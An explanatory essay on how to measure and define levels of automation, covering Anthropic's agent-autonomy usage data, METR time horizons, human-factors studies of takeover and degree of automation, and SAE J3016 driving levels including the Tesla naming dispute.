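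Anthropic attributes this to new users checking each action beforehand, which leaves them little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, though experienced users may also attempt harder tasks that need more correction. Either way, an intervention count is ambiguous unless the rater says whether approvals are interventions. Suppose a new user approves every action in 100 turns of 10 actions each and interrupts five times, while an experienced user approves everything in advance and interrupts nine times. If only interruptions count, the new user has 5 interventions and the experienced user has 9. Counting approvals too raises the new user's total to 1,005 and leaves the experienced user's at 9.

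Approval in advance also measures what the agent is allowed to do, not how closely the user watches it. Someone who turns on automatic approval can keep much of their control by watching every line as it appears, ready to stop the agent. The study's figure is also coarser than the rule in the table, because Anthropic counted sessions with full automatic approval, not the share of actions approved in advance. A user who lets the agent edit files freely but wants to be asked before it deletes one has approved many actions in advance, but not all.

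Anthropic staff intervened an average of 5.4 times per session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The higher success rate makes it less likely that staff had stopped paying attention. But interventions per session also fall if sessions get shorter. A rater can avoid this problem by dividing interventions by the number of actions. A session with three interventions then has a rate of 10% if it contains 30 actions and 1% if it contains 300.

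Anthropic could see individual tool calls, but not whole sessions, from agents that other companies had built on its models. A tool call is a single use of a tool, such as a search or a payment. Claude scored 998,481 of these calls for autonomy on a scale from 1 (the agent seems to follow explicit instructions) to 10 (it seems to operate independently). Anthropic then averaged the scores for groups of similar calls. Sending meeting reminders averaged 7.6, and retrieving patients' medical records averaged 3.2.

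These scores work better as rankings than as amounts. Anthropic set no fixed criteria for each number and relied on Claude's general judgement, so an 8 does not mean twice as much autonomy as a 4. The method also misses anything that happens outside the call. An agent that appears to send reminders by itself may only be adding them to a queue that a person checks every morning.

In the same data, Claude found some human involvement in 87% of the tool calls for the simplest tasks but only 67% of those for highly complex ones. The true figures may be lower, because manual checks showed that Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. One likely reason for the difference is that approving every step is impractical when a task has hundreds. Agents may therefore work with the least supervision on the tasks where mistakes are hardest to spot.

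### Why METR's task lengths are not running times

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, publishes a "time horizon" for each model it tests. This is how long a human expert needs for tasks that the model can complete with a given probability, usually 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* states that this is not how long an agent can act autonomously.

To calculate it, METR hires skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks, which mainly involve software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It averages the times of the successful attempts and uses estimates where it lacks reliable times. The AI agent then makes six attempts at each task, and METR fits a curve to the results. In simplified form, the curve is:

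p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the 50% time horizon, and b sets how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half. If h were 5 hours and b were 1, the agent would have an 80% chance of success on a task that takes a person 75 minutes.

METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at nearly 5 hours, while the 99.9th percentile turn in Claude Code was about 42 minutes. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the 5 hours are a person's working time and the 42 minutes are the agent's. Dividing one by the other therefore doesn't show that even the boldest users allow the agent only a seventh of the independence it could handle. METR reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, and an agent five times as fast would finish a five-hour task in one hour.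 METR's agents also work without interruption, whereas a turn in Claude Code ends at every question or interruption and is counted whether or not the work succeeded.

Anthropic warns that the two figures, 5 hours and 42 minutes, are not directly comparable, but still uses them to suggest that users give models less latitude than the models can handle. This may well be true, but the gap between the figures is poor evidence for it. The longest turns grew steadily, with no jump when a new model came out, which is better evidence because it suggests that people were handing more work to models they already had.

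METR's horizons have since grown much longer and harder to measure precisely. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a horizon of about 12 hours for the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, attributes the wide range to a shortage of long enough tasks. In November 2026, METR published results from an expanded set of tasks, described in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the latest models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of the tasks models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months, a tenfold increase in a year, though most of the human completion times in the new set are estimates.

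The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than their length. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would divide or multiply the horizons by 2.3, turning 40 hours into 17 or 92.

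Raters should not treat each tenfold increase in an AI system's time horizon as the same gain in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that moving from 3 minutes to 30 minutes is much easier for AI than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

AI can also do far worse on ordinary work than on METR's tasks, which are well specified and mostly easy to check. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to estimate horizons for real research tasks at 80% success. Faisal reports these horizons as about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google, and extrapolations from METR's chart as 33 and 41 times as long. The exact ratios deserve some caution because the extrapolations are not METR's own measurements of those models.

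All these horizons measure a model's capability, not how work is divided between the model and its user. Someone using a model with a one-week horizon may still approve every command.

OpenAI's recent usage data come closer to measuring the division of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents inside the company completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without human help. The rate was 79% for checking on the training of models but 25% for complex code that runs finished models. Each rate is the number of tasks the agents finished unaided divided by the number people gave them, so it leaves out tasks that people never handed over. If researchers have 100 tasks, give 20 to an agent and get 10 back complete, the agent's success rate is 50%, but it has done only 10% of the tasks.

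### Reading the code instead of watching the agent

Usage records exist only after people start using a system, and the company that holds them may not share them. Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, propose instead reading an agent's code, specifically the software that connects a language model to its tools and to other agents. As a trial, they rated ten applications that use AutoGen, an open-source framework for building agents, on five attributes.

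| Attribute | Lower autonomy | Middle | Higher autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Conversation only | Specific tools set up beforehand | Can run any code |
| Environment | Limits on internet access, memory and computing | A sealed container protects the host computer | Access to the internet and the host computer |
| Orchestration | Agents interact in a fixed order | Flexible, with a limit on rounds | No limit |
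| Human involvement | Always consults the user | Consults the user about when to stop | Never consults the user |
| Observability | Dashboards or explanations for users | Logs | No logs |

A rater can do much of the rating by looking up settings. In AutoGen, for example, a developer sets an agent's requests for human input to "always", "terminate" or "never". Under "always", the agent asks for input after every step. But if the developer has also set an automatic reply, the agent may carry on after a delay. The difference between waiting for input and carrying on after a delay is close to the difference between levels 5 and 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's list, and a rater who looked only at the main setting would miss it.

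The five scores can conflict. GPT-Academic scores higher than AutoTx, another of the ten applications, on actions, environment and orchestration, but it always consults the user, while AutoTx never does. A rater interested in the harm an agent could cause might reasonably rank GPT-Academic above AutoTx. Human involvement is the more relevant score for the division of work, since the actions and environment scores measure what an agent could affect, and observability measures what people can see.

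Even the human-involvement score is ambiguous when an application contains several agents. Cihon and colleagues write that Dream Team and GraphRAG each have one agent that involves a person and others that do not. Their scoring rule places such mixtures in the middle, but their final scores put Dream Team at the higher level and GraphRAG at the lower one. The rule needs to specify whether one agent that consults a person is enough to lower the score for the whole application.

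Three researchers scored the applications, and their agreement was 0.64 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was only 0.30 for actions, partly because developers can add tools from outside AutoGen. The method is inexpensive and safe because no one has to run the agent, and it suits a first look at many open-source systems. It measures what the code permits, such as running without asking anyone, but not how often the agent gets stuck or whether someone is watching.

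### Two agents, opposite rankings

The level of automation you find depends heavily on what you measure. Suppose a shop tests two AI agents on the same 100 refund requests. The task is to decide each request, pay any refund and write to the customer.

Agent A reads the requests and settles most of them itself, but it stops 10 times, once after every 10 minutes of work, to ask a clerk about a difficult case. Agent B starts with a list of requests that the clerk has already marked "pay" or "refuse". It makes the payments and writes the letters for 100 minutes without stopping. The clerk needs one minute for each decision.

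| Measure | Agent A | Agent B | More automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine's share of refund decisions | 90% | 0% | A |
| Running time without human input | 10 minutes | 100 minutes | B |
| Interventions in the session | 10 | 0 | B |
| Clerk's share of all working time | 9% | 50% | A |

Agent B does better on running time and interventions only because both counts begin after the clerk has finished the list. With the clerk's work included, the last row has 100 minutes of human work alongside Agent B's 100 minutes, compared with 10 alongside Agent A's 100. Collecting such figures for real work takes some effort. METR (2026) explains that measuring how much AI speeds up research requires data on the time people spend prompting, waiting, checking output and writing code by hand, and suggests getting these data from screen recordings or logs from programming tools.

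The share of decisions made by the machine is usually the best measure of how much work it has taken over, with planning and execution reported separately and the person's working time as a check. Running time is more useful if the shop wants to know whether the clerk can leave the desk for an hour. By that measure, Agent B is the better choice, even though the clerk has made every decision for it.

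## Decide where "high" begins

In the refund example, Agent A made 90% of the decisions, which almost anyone would call high automation. The label is harder to choose at 55%. A threshold is easier to defend if something important changes there. Little changes at 50%, though it is an obvious place to draw the line, because a clerk who makes 49% of the decisions has much the same job as one who makes 51%.

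High automation could begin when the machine becomes responsible for responding to problems, when people start to perform differently, when there is too little time for anyone to intervene, or when errors become serious or irreversible. A rater could also call a system highly automated because it does more by itself than most others in its field. The table applies these rules to three systems.

| "High" begins where | Airbag | Car that steers while the driver watches | Software that decides loans, with appeals to staff |
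|---|---|---|---|
| The machine has to respond to trouble | High | Low | High until someone appeals |
| People perform differently because the machine chooses the action | High | High | High |
| Nobody has time to intervene | High | Depends on speed and warning | Depends on how busy the staff are |
| Errors are grave or irreversible | High | High | Low if staff can undo a decision in time |
| The system does more than others in its field | Average, since all airbags act alone | Depends on the other cars | Depends on the other lenders |

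The rules in all but the last row give the same result for the airbag, but they differ on most other cases. Anyone defining "high" therefore has to state which rule they are using.

### Who has to respond when something goes wrong

Some cars steer and control their speed but require the driver to watch the road. Others let drivers read or watch a film until the car alerts them to take over. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies of people taking back control from such cars. Drivers who had to keep watching the road took 2.14 seconds on average, and those who didn't took 2.80 seconds. A difference remained after the analysis adjusted for distraction, urgency and the type of warning.

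The duty also affects what drivers do before any warning. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), a review of earlier studies, concludes that driving with the two systems differs markedly because only the driver of a highly automated car is free to do something else. With either system, drivers who did something else were less aware of their surroundings.

A rater can often apply this rule from the instructions alone. The rule also covers who has to notice that a veto is needed at level 6, a detail missing from Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level list.

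However, people may not use a system as its instructions describe. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) reports mixed findings on cars that leave the driver responsible for watching the road. In some studies, drivers looked away much more often when the automation was on. The rule is therefore better for deciding who is responsible than for predicting who is paying attention.

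### Degree of automation

A threshold could instead depend on how people perform. To find one, researchers have to rank designs, which is awkward when each of the four stages of a task has its own level of automation. Christopher Wickens and other human-factors researchers therefore rank designs by their degree of automation, which is greater when automation covers later stages or works at a higher level within a stage. Hospital software that recommends a treatment has a higher degree of automation than software that only makes a diagnosis, and software that also runs the infusion pump has a higher degree still.

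This ordering can't rank every pair of tools. Suppose one tool makes the whole diagnosis and leaves the treatment to the doctor, while another gives a partial diagnosis and also narrows down the treatments. The first works at a higher level, but the second reaches a later stage. Ranking them would require a common unit for levels and stages, which researchers don't have.

Several airlines had a related problem with policies that arranged cockpit automation in a simple hierarchy of levels, according to Jamieson and Skraaning's *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*. The airlines dropped the hierarchy after some experience, because pilots switch on the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features separately and in many combinations.

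### The step from analysis to action

The best-known evidence for a threshold is a 2014 meta-analysis by Onnasch, Wickens and two colleagues. It combined 18 experiments, each of which compared at least two degrees of automation on the same task. *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* describes the main result with a saying about trees, "the higher they are, the harder they fall." More automation improved performance while the automation worked, but made performance worse when the automation failed.

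Few of the experiments reported effect sizes, so the researchers ranked the designs within each experiment by degree of automation and then ranked their results, treating results that did not differ significantly as ties. They then calculated Kendall's tau, which measures how well two rankings agree. A tau of +1 means the result always rose with automation, −1 means it always fell, and 0 means it had no consistent direction.

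| Measure | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Performance on a second task while the automation works | 8 | +0.29 |
| Performance on a second task after a breakdown | 3 | 0 |
| Workload, as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

Situation awareness is a person's knowledge of what is happening in the task and what the machine is doing. The figures show how consistently each measure rose or fell, not by how much, so a tau of −0.34 does not mean that people performed 34% worse.

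The pattern was much stronger in six experiments that compared automation that only analyses information with automation that also helps to choose an action. Tau rose to +0.68 for performance with working automation and fell to −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. The researchers concluded that automation is most likely to have bad effects when it moves from analysing information to choosing actions. They attribute this to people understanding the situation better when they make the choices themselves, which helps them when they have to take over.

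This is the closest thing to a measured threshold for high automation, but there is little evidence for it. Only two of the six experiments tested people after a breakdown, and both came from a group that included two of the meta-analysis's four researchers. The four researchers also looked for the boundary after seeing the overall results, which makes it easier to mistake a chance pattern for a real one.

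The boundary would also make "high" start surprisingly early on Sheridan and Verplank's list, at level 2 or 3, where the computer begins to help with the choice. By that standard, a navigation app is highly automated as soon as it recommends a route, even if the driver ignores it. In *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?*, Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke draw a similar line for AI decision aids. They call automation moderate if the AI gathers evidence for and against each option, and high if it does the analysis and picks an option separately from the person, who becomes a supervisor. Their argument is conceptual, and they present these tiers as examples along a spectrum.

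### Routine gains and rare failures

If more automation helps on most days and hurts on a few, its value depends on how often it fails. Suppose that a higher degree of automation gains an amount g each time the automation works and costs an extra amount L each time it fails, and that it fails with probability p. It is better on average if:

(1 − p) × g > p × L, which is the same as p < g / (g + L)

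If the automation saves 1 minute on each routine case but a failure adds 99 minutes, it saves time overall as long as it fails less than once in 100 cases. If a failure adds 999 minutes, it has to fail less than once in 1,000. The meta-analysis suggests that both g and L tend to grow as automation increases, but we can't get a value for either from its rankings.

L may also grow over time. In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that automation takes away the practice people need for when they have to take over. The people monitoring automated plants at the time had once run them by hand, and they relied on skills that later generations would not have. A trial held soon after a system is introduced could therefore make failures look less damaging than they will be in twenty years.

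Bainbridge also noticed that operators who ran a plant by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift because they needed time to build up a picture of what the plant was doing. Someone who has to take over from a machine without warning doesn't get that time.

A more recent experiment compares designs on either side of the boundary between analysis and action. Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, gave 204 students a simulated air traffic control task. For half, the software highlighted every pair of aircraft flying at the same height on converging paths, and the student had to judge which pairs would come too close. For the other half, the software itself found the conflicts and moved one of the aircraft. Both versions missed the same 6 of the 30 conflicts. Students with the highlighting software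 resolved the missed conflicts faster.

This supports the boundary, and the experiment is large for the field. But software that misses one conflict in five is far less reliable than anything a real control centre would use, so people may watch it more closely.

### The dispute over nuclear control rooms

Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that these findings apply to experts doing complex work. They point out that only four of the 18 experiments used participants who were not students, and these four show no consistent pattern. Greater automation went with better routine performance among airline pilots and with worse routine performance among military personnel working outside their own expertise. The other two experiments found no effect on routine performance.

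*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) reports a test of the idea on licensed crews in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear power plant. The crews carried out realistic procedures with different degrees of help from a computerised system. Their situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, the opposite of what the meta-analysis predicts. Jamieson and Skraaning found no effect on workload or on performance during failures.

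Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment was not a proper test because the computerised system never failed. The fault was in a valve in the simulated plant, and a system that helps crews manage faults could well help them with that one. The experiment also did not measure performance when everything was working, so it could not show a trade-off between performance in normal operation and performance during failures.

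They had other complaints. The measure of situation awareness tested whether crews knew which readings were important, but a crew can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether it is open. With eight crews in each condition, the experiment might have missed a real effect. The crews' own ratings of how far automation had left them out of the loop did follow the predicted pattern, but Jamieson and Skraaning gave these ratings little weight.

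The point about the valve is convincing, so the simulator study doesn't refute the trade-off. Wickens and colleagues accept that the study leaves open whether the trade-off holds for experts. The disagreement is partly about what counts as a failure. *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024) argues that definitions of failure can be too narrow or too broad, and uses three aviation safety events to challenge the narrow definition. A threshold based on performance during failures also needs a definition of failure.

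Other work in complex settings has found benefits from high automation. In *Impact of Automation*, Balfe et al. found that workload fell as automation increased, in normal and disrupted conditions, and that at the highest level of automation, performance varied least between people. They add that a middle level may provide much of the benefit at lower cost.

### How far the results apply to AI

In the older experiments, the automation usually stopped working or missed something. An AI decision aid can also fail by giving a wrong answer that looks as good as a right one, so the person may never realise they need to take over. For AI aids, testing whether people catch bad advice is therefore more useful than testing how well people work after a breakdown.

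In *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026), accuracy fell from 51% to 34% when an AI gave non-experts misleading advice on an art task, and from 51% to 44% when it misled professionals on a dermatology task. The professionals' smaller drop might reflect their expertise, but the tasks also differed. In the art task, people who best resisted misleading advice tended to do worse when the AI was right, with a correlation of −0.42. Training people to distrust the AI could therefore reduce the benefit of having it.

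These results show that advice can do harm even when a person makes every final decision. They do not show where high automation begins, because they come from comparing misleading advice with no advice, rather than two degrees of automation.

A middle degree of automation is not always a safe compromise either. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) presents a mathematical model of a person who combines a signal from an AI with what they already know. A doctor, for example, might count a test result twice by adding it to the AI's recommendation without realising that the AI has already used it. In the model, when the AI's information overlaps heavily with the person's, this error does so much harm that AI assistance is never the best arrangement. As the AI improves, the best choice switches directly from the person alone to the AI alone.

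The direction of the older findings probably carries over to AI, since people still have to catch errors in choices they did not make. The strength of the effects does not carry over, and researchers cannot assume that the sharp boundary does until they compare AI aids that only analyse with aids that recommend, using experts and realistic error rates.

If a rating must be a single word, level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's list is a more practical threshold for "high" than the level at which a system first recommends an action. From level 6 up, the system acts without waiting for approval, so an error that nobody notices takes effect. This threshold is based on reasoning about how errors get through, not on a measured jump in performance, and the dermatology results show that systems below level 6 can still mislead people.

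### The time test

The power to object is worthless to someone who has no time to use it. A person can intervene only if:

time available > time to notice + time to understand + time to act

The time available runs from the first sign of trouble to the last moment when someone can still prevent the harm. If a level 6 machine waits 5 seconds for a veto but the person needs 30 seconds to understand the proposal, the machine is in practice at level 7, where people learn of an action only afterwards.

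Driving has the best measurements. Takeover time runs from a warning, or from a visible hazard if there is no warning, until the driver first brakes, steers or presses a button. It therefore includes the time to notice the problem, understand it and start to act. Zhang and colleagues collected 520 average takeover times, mostly from driving simulators. The distances in the table are for a car travelling at 110 km/h, or 30.6 metres a second.

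| Condition | Average takeover time | Distance at 110 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest average in any experiment | 0.69 s | 21 m |
| High urgency | 2.25 s | 69 m |
| All conditions | 2.72 s | 83 m |
| Driver holding a device, such as a phone | 3.61 s | 110 m |
| Low urgency | 3.95 s | 121 m |
| Longest average in any experiment | 19.79 s | 605 m |

The longest time came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown. People tend to take longer when they have more time, so this result does not mean that drivers need 20 seconds. Measured times reflect what drivers choose to do as well as what they can do.

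Average takeover times also don't show how long the slowest drivers take. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) lists an experiment in which older drivers who had been reading took 4.33 seconds on average to take over, with a standard deviation of 1.84 seconds. A driver two standard deviations slower than average would need 8 seconds and cover 245 metres. Some would take even longer, because takeover times have a long tail.

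Drivers may also start to steer before they have the car under control. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* cites several studies showing that reaction time alone is a poor measure of takeover quality. To account for this, Liang and colleagues add a buffer to the takeover time. In the studies they used, the takeover time averaged 2.65 seconds and the buffer averaged 6 seconds. At 110 km/h, a car travels 264 metres in the total of 8.65 seconds, about three times as far as in the average takeover time alone.

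The result of the time test can change even when the automation does not. *Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, links alerts to 64.7% shorter takeover times. Zhang and colleagues found a smaller effect, an average reduction of 0.58 seconds. Either effect could let a car with a good alarm pass the test when the same car without one would fail. Simulator times may also differ from times on the road. Liang and colleagues calculate an average of only 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers reported by four vehicle manufacturers.

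An airbag fails the test no matter which alarm is used, because it has to inflate within a few hundredths of a second after a crash begins, and even the shortest average takeover time is more than ten times as long. People can control an airbag only in advance, when they design it or switch it off.

A loan decision may not pass, even though a lender can usually wait for hours or days, because staff time is limited. Suppose software decides 480 applications a day and one employee spends eight hours checking them, which leaves one minute for each. If it takes 10 minutes to understand an application properly, the employee can check 48 a day, and the other 432 get no real review. The lender could fix this by hiring nine more people or delaying decisions, neither of which is possible for an airbag.

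The time test measures human control, not how much work the machine does. It is most useful for checking a level at which someone is supposed to be able to intervene.

### Grave and irreversible errors

Some actions seem to call for a person no matter how well the machine performs. *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (2014) compared pilots working manually, with partial automation and with full automation. Under partial automation, the computer located and identified the target, and the pilot decided whether to release the weapon. Pilots made larger tracking errors manually than with either kind of automation. They responded faster in a monitoring task under partial automation than under full automation.

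The study therefore recommends that pilots keep the final decision. This argument rests on performance, so it would weaken if a later system performed better with no pilot involved. Many people would still want a human to decide, because the decision can kill someone and cannot be reversed.

The seriousness of a task is a poor threshold for high automation, because it concerns the consequences of the work and not who does it. A program that sends meeting reminders and one that sets drug doses may both act entirely alone. Calling only the dosing program highly automated would confuse automation with danger. It is clearer to rate both programs by the same rule and require more human control over the doses. Holmberg and colleagues likewise make the appropriate level of automation depend on the stakes, and accept high automation where little is at risk or time is short.

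Irreversibility is easier to build into a rating because it sets the deadline in the time test. If a bank can recall a payment for 24 hours, staff have a day to catch a mistake after the software has acted, but if the payment can't be recalled, they have to catch it beforehand. So people can have very different amounts of control over two payment systems that use the same software.

### Comparison with the rest of the field

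A rater can compare systems with each other instead of looking for a natural boundary, for example by calling the most automated quarter of a field "high". This suits a buyer choosing between similar products, and it needs only a ranking, which is all that the degree of automation provides.

Under a relative threshold, a system's label depends on the other systems. Suppose that 20 hospitals use dosing software and the five most automated programs count as high. If ten of the other hospitals switch to software that is more automated than any of these, the original five no longer count as high, although neither the programs nor the jobs of the nurses who use them have changed. A relative threshold would also label most passenger lifts, for example, "low" or "average", even though nearly all of them run without an operator.

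A relative rating also cannot show whether a dosing program is more automated than a lift. A rater who uses this method should name the comparison group and the date, and should not use it to judge whether people can still intervene.

### How much risk is acceptable

Experiments can estimate how often a system fails, how quickly people respond and how much worse they perform after relying on it, but they cannot determine how many failures are acceptable in return for better routine performance. That choice is implicit in the value of L in the break-even formula. Minutes lost can be compared directly with minutes saved, but comparing a rare death with a small daily convenience requires a judgement about what each is worth, and the people who get the convenience may not be the ones at risk.

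Research on takeover times shows how such judgements affect a threshold. The time budgets that Liang and colleagues list as suggestions range from 5 to 15 seconds, partly because researchers had different goals. One team accepted 10 seconds as both safe and efficient. Another asked older people about their experience and found they preferred 45 seconds to 15. A third tested buffers of 3, 4, 5 and 6 seconds and concluded drivers needed at least 4, because that was the shortest buffer that kept collisions within a limit the team had set in advance. A stricter limit could have led to a longer minimum from the same data.

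## Use the scales of transport and medicine

Anyone defining levels of automation can borrow terms that several fields have already agreed on, but the same word can mean different things in different fields. A car with "high driving automation" and a surgical robot with "high autonomy" are both at level 4 on scales that run from 0 to 5. The car has to bring itself to a safe stop when something fails, with no help from the people inside, whereas the robot works under the supervision of a qualified doctor.

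### Cars: who drives, who watches and who takes over

The levels for cars come from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), better known as J3016. SAE, an association of engineers, wrote the current text with ISO, the international standards body. A project page from the German standards body DIN, *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, lists a revision that began in August 2023 and has reached a committee draft.

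SAE first defines the task to be automated. The "dynamic driving task" is everything a driver does in real time: steering, accelerating and braking, watching the road, responding to what happens there, planning manoeuvres and signalling. It excludes choosing the destination and the time of the trip, so a car can reach the top level while its passenger still decides where to go.

The table shows how the levels divide this task. SAE's term for operating conditions is the "operational design domain".

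| Level | SAE's name | Steering and speed | Watching and responding | Fallback | Operating conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No Driving Automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1 | Driver Assistance | System does one, driver the other | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2 | Partial | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3 | Conditional | System | System | Person ready to take over | Limited |
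| 4 | High | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5 | Full | System | System | System | Unlimited |

SAE's levels count only sustained automation. Automatic emergency braking and stability control intervene briefly and don't change the driver's job, so a car with only these two features is at Level 0. Shneiderman lists airbags and anti-lock brakes as examples of high automation. Both classifications can be right, because he rates a device while it is acting and SAE rates the drive as a whole.

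SAE International also applies the level to the feature in use, not to the car. One car might offer cruise control at Level 1, motorway assistance at Level 2, a traffic-jam feature at Level 3 and automatic parking at Level 4. With all these features switched off, the car is at Level 0.

### From Level 2 to Level 3

At Level 2 the car steers and controls its speed, but it can miss things on the road, so the driver has to watch the whole time. At Level 3 the system also watches the road. The person in the driver's seat may stop supervising but has to stay receptive to a request to take over. They also have to notice obvious faults that may not trigger a request, such as a broken suspension part.

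A Level 3 system keeps driving for at least several seconds after it issues a takeover request. That is long enough for the average driver in takeover experiments to take control, but perhaps not for the slowest.

SAE assigns these roles based on a system's design and instructions, regardless of what people do in practice. A level therefore shows who is supposed to respond, but not whether they would. Someone who falls asleep in a Level 3 car is still its fallback, and the car is still at Level 3. Similarly, a driver who ignores the road while cruise control is on is still the driver.

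### From Level 3 to Level 4

At Level 4, the system itself is the fallback. Whenever it fails or is about to leave its operating conditions, it has to reach a "minimal risk condition" without help from a person. SAE defines this as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. A feature that can pull onto an empty hard shoulder by itself but needs a person where the road has no shoulder is therefore still Level 3.

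Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) criticises the term "minimal risk condition" as ambiguous. The step to "High" depends on this term, and SAE's own examples of it range from stopping in the current lane to driving back to a depot. A Level 3 car may also stop in its lane if its user ignores a request to take over. SAE classes that stop as a "failure mitigation strategy" performed by the vehicle, not as fallback performed by the driving system. A bystander who sees a car standing in the middle lane with its hazard lights flashing would need the design documents to tell which of the two has happened.

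Human control also changes between Levels 3 and 4. Up to Level 3, the system disengages immediately when the user asks, but at Levels 4 and 5 it may delay, for example until it has stopped the car. A Level 3 car is therefore a good example of the combination Shneiderman recommends, since the machine does the entire driving task and the person can take over at once. SAE would not describe it this way, because it avoids the word "control" due to the different ways engineers, lawyers and the public use it.

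J3016 has two possible thresholds for high automation. SAE groups Levels 3 to 5 as "automated driving" but calls only Level 4 "High". Researchers have not always followed this usage. For example, the 2014 review of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving used "highly automated" for cars whose drivers were free to do something else, which Level 3 already allows. A reader who takes the term in such a study to mean Level 4 could wrongly conclude that the car needed no human fallback.

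### Why the operating conditions belong in the label

Level 5 differs from Level 4 only in the conditions in which the system can drive. At both levels the system drives, monitors the road and handles its own failures, but a Level 4 system does so only in certain places, at certain speeds or in certain weather. A Level 5 system can drive wherever and whenever a typically skilled person could. It may still have to pull over and wait in a white-out snowstorm or a flood, because a person would have to stop as well.

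SAE acknowledges that its scale combines the division of roles with the conditions under which that division holds, so it asks anyone describing a feature from Level 1 to Level 4 to state both. The level alone is a poor guide to how difficult the driving is. Airport shuttles on enclosed courses have operated at Level 4 for decades, because barriers keep everything else off their route. A Level 3 car in mixed traffic and bad weather needs much more capable technology.

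For this reason SAE calls its levels nominal, meaning the numbers are names and do not rank features by merit or sophistication. It also rejects fractions such as Level 2.5, because the levels depend on yes-or-no questions about who does what, such as whether someone has to be ready to take over.

A narrow set of operating conditions is weak evidence that the technology has low capability. SAE notes that a manufacturer may restrict the conditions for commercial reasons, such as managing its own risk.

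### Who assigns the level, and what the product is called

The manufacturer assigns a feature's level. SAE holds that no set of tests could conclusively establish the level, because it expresses what the manufacturer designed the feature to do. A prototype intended for Level 4 counts as Level 4 even while a test driver supervises it. A Level 5 feature stays at Level 5 even if it encounters one road it cannot handle.

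Outsiders can still challenge the level a maker claims. If a feature described as Level 4 occasionally relies on a remote person for fallback, it is Level 3 under SAE's definitions. But to show this, an outsider needs to know that the remote person exists and what the maker expects of them, and a test drive may not reveal either.

A product's name can suggest more automation than its level provides. SAE advises against the term "self-driving" because people use it for cars with no driver present, cars whose driver is not driving, and cars that automate any part of the driving task. Tesla used the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" for features that a driver has to supervise. Its marketing also described a system designed for trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". In December 2025, California's Department of Motor Vehicles ruled that both names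 were misleading and violated state law (California DMV, *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, 2025).

The administrative law judge wrote that the naming followed an "unlawful tradition of intentionally using ambiguity", according to Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30 day California sales suspension after dropping misleading Autopilot marketing* (2026). The judge proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days. The department permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to deal with the name "Autopilot" before the dealer suspension would begin. Tesla avoided that suspension by dropping the name from its California marketing, according to the California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026). It had already changed the other name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)".

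The added word improves the label because buyers can see from it who the fallback is. The cars and the work drivers had to do did not change.

Private claims over the same marketing are unresolved. In October 2026, a US appeals court threw out an order letting California customers sue as a class, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026). The drivers then asked the full court to clarify the standard for certifying a class, as Law360's *Tesla Drivers Urge Full 9th Circ. To Save False Ad Class* reports. The dispute is about whether buyers can sue together, so it does not overturn the department's finding about the names.

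China Daily's *Automated driving global code greenlit* (2026) reports that regulators approved the first global technical regulation on automated driving systems in June 2026. SAE uses the term "automated driving system" only for Levels 3 to 5, which excludes any feature that a driver has to supervise.

### Trains: which jobs remain on board

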